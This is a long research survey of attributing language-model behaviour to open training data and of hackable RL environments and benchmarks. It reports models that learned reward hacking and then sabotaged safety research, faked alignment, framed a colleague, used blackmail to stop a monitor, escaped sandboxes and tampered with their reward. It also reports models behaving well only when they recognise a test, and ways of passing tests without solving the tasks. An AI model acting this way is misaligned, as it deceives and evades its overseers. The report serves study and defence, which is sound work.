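A missing match proves little either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival tool on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Text matching is useful for checking a quotation or a suspicious fact, but it is little help in tracing a habit such as flattery, because a flattering response need not repeat any sentence from the data.

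### Comparing activations in OLMo 2

A third approach uses *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used them to trace a fault in OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Before preference tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After tuning, it still refused the original request but complied in 95% of attempts when the user added "(no more than 50 words)". Other instructions about length or format had a similar effect on other harmful requests.

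The method has five steps:

1. Collect prompts to which the model responds differently before and after preference tuning.
2. Run both responses through the earlier checkpoint and average the activations over each. Subtract the average for the old response from the average for the new one. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the change in behaviour.
3. Do the same for every preference pair in the training data, subtracting the rejected response from the preferred one.
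4. Rank the pairs by the *cosine similarity* between their vectors and the behaviour vector.
5. Remove or alter the pairs at the top, repeat the preference tuning, and test the new model.

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of their length:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. A behaviour vector of (3, 4) and a pair vector of (4, 3) give a score of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, so training on this pair probably encourages the behaviour. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes the pair's vector to (−4, −3) and its score to −0.96. Swapping should reduce the behaviour more than removing the pair would, because training on the swapped pair probably discourages the behaviour.

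Xiao and Aranguri built a behaviour vector from 150 harmful requests and used it to rank 378,000 pairs of responses in the training data. They tested the retrained models on 120 other harmful requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the responses in those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Once they had the vector, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for asking a language model to judge each pair. The two more expensive methods did better when the team removed only a few pairs, but worse when it removed 30,000.

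The top-ranked pairs show how the fault arose. Most involved requests for crude or sexual stories with detailed style instructions, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. But some of the refusals look excessive, such as declining to write a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Teaching a model to refuse all such requests would make it overcautious, and the altered models did refuse slightly more harmless requests.

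Twenty language models had written the responses, and the largest improvement, 84%, came from dropping every pair that involved any of four of them. This result needs some caution because four ways of ranking the models picked four different sets, and the 84% seems to be the result for the best-performing set. If all 20 models contributed equally, dropping four would also remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the other experiments.

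### Predicting what Dolci would teach

Xiao and Aranguri started with a fault they already knew about. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, also from Goodfire, tried to find faults before preference tuning began. They ran the roughly 260,000 preference pairs in Ai2's Dolci dataset through a model and used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network, to break the model's activations down into features. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as refusing or using bold text. They recorded which features were more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and predicted that those features would become more common after training.

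Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how behaviour changed (R² of 0.9). For behaviours tied to one kind of prompt, they accounted for 58%. Such groups of prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. The team measured these changes on prompts from Dolci, so the 90% may not hold for very different prompts.

One prediction was that preference tuning would make models comply with more harmful requests, and this happened in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example of the preference pairs that caused it. The prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer in some substance. The preferred response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After training on such pairs, a model that used to refuse tried to help a user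 who claimed to be a novelist with details of an illegally modified gun.

The way Ai2 made the pairs may explain this. Ettinger and colleagues built many of them by pairing a preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model with a rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller, assuming the larger model's response is better. If the small model refuses a harmful request and the large one complies, that rule labels compliance as preferred. About 27,000 of Dolci's preference prompts come from safety datasets, so this could have happened many times. Ai2's summary safety score showed little sign of the problem, going from 89.5 before preference tuning to 89.9 after for the 7B Instruct model.

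Goodfire sells a platform, Silico, built on these techniques, so it benefits if public datasets contain many surprises. Another team, however, found the same pattern with a different method. It tested Olmo 3 7B at five stages of training on 43,960 questions, each involving a choice between two values. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model towards values the team classed as safe, such as sensitivity to trauma and age-appropriate content. Preference tuning partly reversed this, and reinforcement learning changed little. Many of these shifts seem to reflect a single tendency to refuse, rather than dozens of separate values. The team had mixed success predicting the shifts from the data.

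Faults in Dolci were easier to find than to fix. For harmful requests, Bhalla and colleagues had the most consistent success with *reward shaping*, which subtracts an unwanted concept's contribution from the training signal. It restored or increased refusals while keeping much of the improvement in general ability. They had less success with four narrower habits: flattering users who ask pseudo-profound physics questions, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, inventing links on sensitive topics, and writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Only the habit of inventing links decreased by a statistically reliable amount. No developer would have thought to test for the fan fiction. Removing examples of it from the preference data did not remove the habit, and the team then found a much larger group of examples in the supervised fine-tuning data.

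### Patterns nobody meant to teach

Developers assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each made for one purpose, and a model can learn accidental features of each. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such faults with an automated tool that repeatedly adjusts its prompts towards those that trigger them. The tool only needs to send prompts, so it also works on closed models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. The team, which included Anthropic employees, suspected that training data caused such faults but could demonstrate this only for Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that Ai2 post-trained on public data.

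One method of tracing a fault uses a language model to write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "contains code". A second tool then finds the 1,000 response descriptions closest to the fault and counts how often each prompt feature occurs with them. Tülu 3, for example, sometimes answered ordinary questions with code if the user wrote formally. Of the 1,000 closest matches, 831 had formal prompts. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

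A correlation like this could still be a coincidence, so Murray and colleagues tested another fault by retraining. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with responses that corrected the mistake. The model had apparently learned to reject the wording of the question instead of checking whether the claim was true. Training with fewer of these examples reduced the fault, and so did adding questions in the same form about real inventions. The second remedy is attractive because it still teaches the model to correct false claims, and the retrained models rejected more than 90% of them.

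Those 250 questions belong to the CoCoNot dataset. Ettinger and colleagues list 10,957 CoCoNot prompts in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, so anyone can check whether the newer model has the same fault and whether Ai2 added anything to balance it.

Accidental patterns in training data also distort test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of the responses use a Python library that the finished model can't run. When the team added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model wrote as if it were using the library 50% more often and got more answers wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics did not remove this behaviour. But the team traced faults only to the supervised fine-tuning data, and did not repeat the later training stages in its retraining experiments.

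### When removing the suspects changes nothing

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee report that filtering mostly didn't work on the ordinary habits of a chat assistant, though they had expected it to work there too. They fine-tuned the midtrained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for the version that reasons before it answers. They chose seven behaviours, including using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with what happened when they removed the same number at random.

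For every behaviour except refusal, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, and often worse. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the highest-ranked 10% of examples did not make the model use such phrases less. Deleting the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. One apparent success, on mentions of ethical frameworks, came from a training run that had largely failed to turn the model into an assistant.

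Faulty methods probably don't explain this, because most of them worked on a fault whose source was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time, an instance of *emergent misalignment*. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 that a language-model judge ranked highest lowered it to zero, and using a simple classifier trained on activations instead lowered it to 2.7%. An approximate influence function lowered it only to 12.2%, hardly better than random removal, even though 71% of the examples it removed were financial advice.

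They think fine-tuning did not teach the model most of these habits. The midtraining data already contained many examples of assistants at work, and in their view almost any further training on assistant-style data made the model behave more consistently like those assistants, including their habits. When they trained on coding problems alone, all the behaviours except refusal appeared to some degree. Refusal increased only after they added back the examples their methods had picked out. Starting from a checkpoint before midtraining made filtering somewhat more effective for the two behaviours they tried, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it.

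The experiment was a small-scale imitation of Ai2's training. Rosser and Lee trained a small set of added weights on 1% of the data, and only 49% of the resulting model's responses counted as at all usable, against 98% for the official model. Removing 2,500 examples didn't change the behavior, but filtering might work at full scale, where the model learns more from fine-tuning.

### Do these results conflict?

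| Study | Data | Behaviour | How they tested the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matlin and Chakraborty (Ai2) | Olmo 3 pretraining text | Social reasoning | Unlearning influential documents | Larger drop than with random literature |
| Xiao and Aranguri | OLMo 2 preference pairs | Complying with harmful requests that include a format instruction | Removing or swapping pairs, then retraining | 63% and 78% less |
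| Bhalla and colleagues | Dolci preference pairs | Complying with harmful requests; four narrow habits | Retraining with altered rewards or data | Refusals recovered; one narrow habit reliably reduced |
| Murray and colleagues | Tülu 3 fine-tuning examples | Rejecting true facts | Retraining with fewer or balancing examples | Fault reduced |
| Rosser and Lee | 1% of Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples | Seven assistant habits | Removing top-ranked examples, then retraining | Only refusal clearly responded |

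The findings of Rosser and Lee and of Goodfire conflict less than they seem to. Refusal was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could change by filtering, and Goodfire's main successes also involved refusal. Xiao and Aranguri chose requests that the model refused before preference tuning and complied with afterwards, so that stage must have caused the change. By contrast, Rosser and Lee's model could already produce most of the behaviours they tried to remove.

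The type of data also matters. Subtracting the rejected response in a preference pair from the chosen one leaves mostly what the label rewards, but a fine-tuning example has no rejected response to subtract. Rosser and Lee therefore had to adapt Goodfire's method, using the shift in activations between the base model and the fine-tuned one. Because their method differed, their result is not a failed replication of the OLMo 2 study.

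Their work does undermine the idea that every behaviour can be traced to a small group of examples. Any ranking will put some examples at the top, even if the behaviour comes from the dataset as a whole. A ranking also doesn't explain why the examples at the top outweighed those at the bottom. In OLMo 2, the examples at the bottom taught the model to refuse. Goodfire's trouble with the fan fiction also suggests that some behaviours can't be traced to a few examples, since the habit persisted after its most obvious source was removed.

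Published data therefore seems useful for correcting faults that are narrow, recent and clearly labelled, but much less useful for correcting general traits. Nobody has shown which group a trait like dishonesty belongs to. A useful next experiment would trace the same habits through midtraining and post-training together, at full scale. Outsiders have the data to do this, but few can afford it.

### Random rewards and leaked test questions

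Published data can also help outsiders check whether an improvement is real. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could make a model better at mathematics even when the rewards were random and so contained no information about which answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with random rewards, and 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

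Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was *clipping*, a limit on how far each update can move the model. Clipping can favour whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen tended to reason in computer code, which helps with mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributed the gains to contamination instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated calculations, which Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation, proposing that random rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers.

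*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It attributes the gains mainly to the model's strength, though it notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination. A strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

Nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's training data for MATH-500. The reconstruction test is strong evidence that the problems were in the data, but it can't show how many copies there were, at which stage they were used in training, or whether they included worked solutions. Those details matter for estimating how much of the gain was recall.

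Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) could at least use OLMo 2 to find out when random rewards begin to work. They took checkpoints from throughout training and trained each one the same way with reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, and random rewards by only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of midtraining, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. The problems were new, so the model can't have been remembering their answers, and contamination can't be the whole explanation.

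The effect varied widely between runs and checkpoints. Four of the eight runs at that checkpoint accounted for most of the gain, and the average change at twelve midtraining checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. To test whether the model gained more after midtraining because it produced better responses to reward, Mao and colleagues also trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first midtraining checkpoint on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more. Something else about the model had changed, and the published midtraining data is the obvious place to look for the cause.

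Olmo 3 RL-Zero offers a cleaner comparison than Qwen because Ai2 had already checked its tasks for overlap with the earlier training data. A researcher can repeat the random-reward experiment on it and largely rule out leaked questions as the reason for any gain. They can also repeat the overlap check, perhaps with a stricter rule that catches paraphrases. Open data can settle whether a question leaked, but why random rewards work is a separate question that is still disputed.

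### What needed public data, and what didn't

Some of this research would have been possible without any published data. Murray and colleagues found faults in closed models using only prompts. Tracking Olmo 3's values through training required checkpoints, as did the main random-reward experiments on OLMo 2. Tracing a fault to particular examples required the data, and testing a correction also required the training code and a checkpoint from just before the relevant training stage.

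A developer could have done all of this privately, since the methods also work on secret datasets. Ai2 acknowledges that tracing an ability through a full training dataset has mostly happened inside large companies. A company could also offer a search tool like OLMoTrace without releasing its corpus, although users would see short extracts. But a developer that has the data may not notice what is wrong with it. Ai2 had all of Dolci's preference pairs before anyone else did, and released them with the fault.

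Managed access would probably have been enough for Goodfire, an established company with a clear research plan. Ai2 (2026) quotes two Goodfire researchers as needing the individual preferred and rejected responses and a training process they could repeat one part at a time. A secure server could provide both. Managed access would have suited Xiao and Aranguri's collaboration less well, since it began in a mentoring programme, as it would Rosser and Lee's, which was mostly a short trial project in another such programme. Rosser and Lee could also test a version of Goodfire's method on closely related data without asking Goodfire or Ai2, and then publish a disappointing result. An access committee might have allowed that test, but Goodfire, which was selling the method, had little reason to arrange it.

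So far, outsiders have corrected only their own copies. Ai2's September 2026 account of the Goodfire work describes experiments that reduced the fault, but it doesn't mention a corrected version of Dolci or of the official Olmo models. Anyone who trains on the original dataset will still train the same fault into their model, unless they know about it and correct the data themselves.

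## Whether public environments are sound, and what later models learn from them

The fault in Dolci made models comply with requests they used to refuse. A fault in an RL environment could do wider damage, because a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may start to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025, after letting models learn to reward hack in coding environments from the company's own training. In unrelated tests, the models then sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. This is a form of emergent misalignment, like the misaligned answers that Rosser and Lee got from a model trained on risky financial advice.

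If the effect is general, a test suite that rewards cheating is a safety problem as well as a source of bad code. But outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's result directly, since the environments and Claude's weights are private.

### Repeating the result with public models

A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, rebuilt the experiment from public parts in March 2026. Golechha, Black and Bloom explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that they chose Olmo 3 because Ai2 published every stage of its training, with checkpoints. In one version of Anthropic's experiment, the model learns how to cheat from documents it trains on before RL. Copying that version properly requires a model from before post-training and examples to turn it into an assistant. Ai2 published both for Olmo 3. The team also used two open-weight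 models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, but had to add the documents after OpenAI's post-training.

The environment consisted of competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The team deliberately left three gaps that each let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. In the *prompted* version, the team described the gaps in the instructions and told the model not to use them. In the *document* version, the instructions didn't mention the gaps, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that did. All four models learned to cheat in the prompted version under most settings. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

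The team then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model is a trading assistant that will gain influence if its firm catches one more human colleague breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. In another, the company is about to install a system that detects misalignment, and the model could use blackmail to stop it. The table shows how often the models misbehaved in the most misaligned prompted runs and in every document run where the model learned to cheat.

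| Model | How it knew about the gaps | Framed a colleague | Tried to stop the monitor | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt (two runs) | 18%, 18% | 1%, 2% | 4.0%, 4.3% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents (two runs) | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% | 12.8%, 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents (two runs) | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% | 6.3%, 5.7% |

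The overall rate includes other tests, on which the models rarely misbehaved. Golechha and colleagues seem to have calculated it by adding up the results and dividing by six, the number of tests in Anthropic's study, although they dropped two of those tests as unsuitable for open models. Dividing by the four they kept would give the worst run a rate of about 19%.

These results support Anthropic's finding, but less strongly than a clean replication would. Most of the increase came from the colleague scenario. Olmo 7B also drifted towards misalignment when it trained in the same environment with the gaps closed, so the effect of cheating on that model is uncertain. GPT-OSS 120B changed very little. Anthropic had prevented the wider misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The technique didn't clearly help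 Olmo 7B, and the highest rates in the two scenarios came from runs that used it.

Stricter grading explains part of the difference. Anthropic's original graders often marked confused or garbled answers as misaligned, and small models give many such answers, so the team replaced the graders. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that a model can memorise three ways to cheat without developing a general tendency to cheat. A reader of their post found some support for this after downloading one of the published checkpoints. When the reader deleted the reasoning the model wrote before answering, it still cheated 20 times out of 20.

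A second open experiment gave a clearer result. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to cheat. Here, inoculation prompting reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never cheated.

Anthropic has since tried the experiment on environments with unintended flaws. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large model trained on 80 of the company's own environments, all of which its checks had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It did so more than before this training, and more than Anthropic's public models did. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which covers the same experiment, reports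 no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. The model's misalignment therefore looks narrower than in the 2025 study, and mostly aimed at scoring highly on the current task. Anthropic now considers flawed environments "disproportionately large contributors" to misaligned behaviour.

### How often public tests accept wrong answers

Public environments have many accidental gaps. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for them in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Developers mostly use it to test models, but its tasks have the same parts as the calendar bug.

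Rajan asked a model to write patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The audit then ran each passing patch and the project's official fix on a range of inputs, and counted the patch only if the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found one for 57.8% of tasks on average over three runs. The tests were the same, so a single figure for an environment's soundness doesn't mean much without the name of the attacking model, and an environment that seems safe with this year's model may not be safe with the next one.

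Comparing each supposed cheat with the official fix also matters. An earlier version of the paper gave the first figure as 28.6%, but that included three tasks where the supposed cheat was the official fix.

Both rates probably overstate the danger in training. The attackers saw the first 30 lines of the official fix, with instructions not to copy it, and a model in training wouldn't have that excerpt. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32% of tasks. A patch can also be a reasonable repair even if it behaves differently from the official fix on inputs the bug report doesn't cover. Counting only differences on inputs from the report, Sonnet 5.5's rate with the excerpt was 21.8%. The 49 tasks also come from only two projects.

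Rajan's check of actual training data avoids most of these problems, because no attacker was involved. The public dataset SWE-smith includes 5,016 trajectories that its developers used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the official fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from that fix on a case from the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of a list. A reviewing model judged 60 of the patches, or 6.9%, to be wrong even though they had passed the tests. When a second model also reviewed them, the share was 6.4% if both models had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if one was enough. No person labelled any of the patches. A later pass over the rest of the dataset brought the number judged wrong to 324, about 6.5% of all the trajectories.

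Some of the wrong fixes are tricks, such as a patch that handles only the exact case in the test. Others look like ordinary bugs, like one that made a login system stop checking whether the connection was encrypted. The rate was 5.4% in the training data from another public environment, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a newer set from NVIDIA.

Tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal have similar problems. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three leading models could pass 1,860 such tasks without doing them. The models couldn't see the verifiers, but they succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular test of AI agents, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable. A judging model decided what counted as cheating, and people who checked 49 of the exploitable environments found no mistakes.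 An earlier audit, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), found that 16% of 1,968 tasks were exploitable. The two estimates aren't independent, because some of the same researchers worked on both papers.

Some benchmarks have flaws in the infrastructure their tasks share, rather than in individual tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor and ran it on ten public agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench, one short file made nearly every test report success.

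Tests can also reject correct solutions. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI reports checking tasks that models often failed and finding that at least 59.4% of them had this flaw. In RL, a model that properly fixed the bug in such a task would get no reward, and perhaps only a model that cheated would get one. Anthropic includes tasks that are impossible without cheating among the defects it blames for misalignment.

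Private environments have flaws too. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. The 10% figure can't be compared with those from Rajan or from Zeng and colleagues, because each used different attackers and a different definition of a flaw. But Anthropic's finding counts against the idea that environments are unsound because they are public.

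### Whether leaky tests do much harm

A gap in a test matters only if a model exploits it. An attacker could cheat on 9 of the 112 tasks in one current coding benchmark, but when Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches that five leading models wrote for it, only 12 (0.9%) were clearly wrong. Models mostly don't exploit gaps they aren't looking for. Reinforcement learning makes exploitation more likely, because it reinforces whatever earns a reward.

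Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what happens in training. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and analysis before collecting the data. The study used 250 short programming exercises from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per exercise. A related project wrote about a hundred more tests for each. Zhang trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, in the same way for 400 steps, rewarding half with the original tests and half with the extra ones.

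On exercises that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The leaky tests raised reward during training by 8.37 points but hardly affected what the models could do afterwards. Two more small models showed no harm beyond the same margin.

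The way GRPO assigns credit helps explain this. Suppose four of eight attempts at the calendar bug pass, two with a proper repair and two with a faulty one that the tests miss. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so all four passing attempts get an advantage of +1. Training reinforces the faulty repairs as much as the proper ones and doesn't shift the model from one kind to the other. It does harm when every passing attempt in a group is faulty, because it then reinforces only wrong code. By the stricter tests, this happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass. Even so, the share of faulty passes didn't grow during training, and the models had made the same kinds of mistake before it began.

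This is good evidence that a moderately leaky test suite doesn't ruin a small model in a short run, but it is much weaker evidence about misalignment. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs were genuinely wrong, but Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating among them. A weak test for one exercise rewards a wrong program that is useless on the next exercise. In the UK experiment, a model that found a gap could use it on every problem for the rest of its training. The flaws in shared machinery that Wang and colleagues found are therefore probably more dangerous than a larger number of weak individual tests, particularly when models are strong enough to discover those flaws.

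Zhang also showed that developers can find weak tests before training on them by sampling 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on each answer. During training, 45.9% of rewarded answers to the flagged exercises failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% for the other exercises. This check requires a second, better set of tests, which most environments don't have.

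Public environments carry an extra risk because a flaw in one can reach many models. At least two models, R2EGym-32B and an agent called DeepSWE, have trained on R2E-Gym, and anyone can download SWE-smith's trajectories, which include wrong fixes. Two known models is not many, but there is no public count of developers who have trained on these sets, since most don't disclose their training data. Sharing can also spread corrections. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in R2E-Gym and two other public sets and reported better results from training on them.

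### Whether anyone repairs the flaws

Tests written to block cheating can also reject correct solutions. Rajan had a model write tests to block the cheats it had found, and the official fix failed 61.9% of those that gave a clear result, so training on them would have punished correct work. A judging model rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests showed that only one was. Repairs improved once Rajan kept only tests that the official fix passed and the wrong patch failed. By November 2026 there was a working test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith.

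Zeng and colleagues got further by automating the whole cycle. Their system moves the verifier to a separate sandbox and copies in only the files it needs to score, so the model being tested can't tamper with it. Then one model attacks the task and another repairs any flaws the attack exposed, for up to 15 rounds. A repair counts only if earlier honest solutions still pass and a model starting afresh can still solve the task. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, which is stronger than the models that made the repairs, succeeded on three public collections.

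| Tasks | Attempt | Before | Verifier moved | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102) | Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| | Cheating | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| | Cheating, with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench (53) | Honest | 98.7% | 100% | 98.1% |
| | Cheating | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% |
| | Cheating, with the verifier's code | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| SETA (155) | Honest | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
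| | Cheating | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| | Cheating, with the verifier's code | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

The repairs greatly reduce ordinary cheating with little loss of honest success. Without the checks on each repair, honest success on Terminal-Bench would have fallen to 71.2%. But the team left out tasks that the weaker model couldn't solve, and those may be more difficult to repair. Wang and colleagues' system also cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly all to under 10% on the four benchmarks it tried to fix, though they picked benchmarks without fatal design flaws.

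The maintainers of popular benchmarks repair them but miss some flaws. Terminal-Bench's official repository has adopted an earlier version of Zeng and colleagues' loop to look for exploits. According to Rajan, the team behind SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks sampled from the new version and could still cheat on 23. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed problems in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.0, but not the problems that led to four wrong passes Rajan had found on the leaderboard.

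Those are well-known benchmarks, and a bad score on them embarrasses people. Nobody faces that pressure to fix a training set released with a paper and then left alone. Rajan has published the flagged training cases, so later developers can remove them, but that doesn't change models already trained on the old data. Anthropic could stop using its flawed environments until they were fixed, whereas nobody can take a published dataset out of use in that way. Even so, Anthropic was slow to deal with the flaws in its environments. It later wrote, in an account of security incidents involving its models, that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

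### When the tests become training data

When an environment is published, web crawls pick up its tasks, tests and solutions, along with blog posts and forum threads that discuss them, and later models learn from that text. This inflates the models' scores, as the dispute over Qwen and MATH-500 showed, and coding benchmarks have the same problem.

Rajan accidentally found a possible case of a model reproducing fixes from its training data. When Sonnet 5.5 had to write cheating patches without seeing the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched that fix except for spacing and similar details. When it could see part of the fix and had to avoid it, only 6 of 141 did. The model may instead have arrived at the fixes independently, because the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the right one.

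Publishing a verifier could also help models cheat. Zeng and colleagues found that Opus 5 cheated successfully on 12.1% of attempts at the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, and on 63.1% when it could read the verifier's code. A model that had memorised a public verifier during pretraining might cheat at a rate between the two. But the results also support letting auditors read the code. When the attacking model in the repair loop couldn't see the verifier, it missed so many gaps that Opus 5 still cheated successfully on 91.2% of attempts at the "repaired" tasks. Since access to the code helps with both cheating and repair, a developer could give auditors the verifier first, repair it, and then publish it.

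Published safety tests might also teach a model what a test looks like, so that it behaves well only when it recognises one. Golechha and colleagues ran a small experiment on this with an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat. Telling the model that it was being evaluated reduced its misalignment more than telling it to act ethically did. The model was also well behaved in every answer where it wrote that it was in a test. The differences were small and the team tried only two models, so they don't put much weight on the result. The experiment also doesn't show where a model gets its idea of a test. Published evaluations are a plausible source, but so are research papers, news stories and the model's own training.

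### Canary strings, private tests and signed environments

The oldest precaution is a *canary string*, a unique random code that authors put in every file of a test. Developers who want to keep the test out of their training data can search for the code and remove any document that contains it. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) puts a different code in each task and can also give each partner a copy with its own code, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the partner who leaked it. Ghosh doesn't test whether these codes keep tasks out of training data.

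The code probably offers only modest protection. It works only if the developer filters for it, and a developer that wants a high score has little incentive to. People who quote a task in a blog post usually leave the code out, and a model that paraphrases the task would too. Many coding tasks also come from public software projects, whose history contains the official fix without the identifying code. Outsiders can search an open corpus for the code, but with a closed model they can only ask the model to recite it. A model that can recite the code has very probably seen the files, but one that can't may still have seen them.

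RL environments pose a further difficulty because people publish them for training. A model that trains in an environment attempts the tasks and gets rewards, while a model trained on a web crawl that includes the environment's files may read the solutions and grading code. A canary can help keep those files out of crawled data while still allowing training in the environment. After either kind of exposure, the environment is no longer a fair test for that model, so its developers need to keep some tasks private.

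Ghosh released 3 of 21 tasks and shares the other 18 only with researchers on request and with companies under a commercial licence. This should work much better than a canary for as long as the tasks stay secret. But testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the tasks to those servers. Private tests also miss out on outside audits, and the SWE-bench results suggest that a test nobody has attacked is likely to have gaps. Letting a few approved auditors attack the private tasks would help, as would publishing old tasks once a newer set replaces them.

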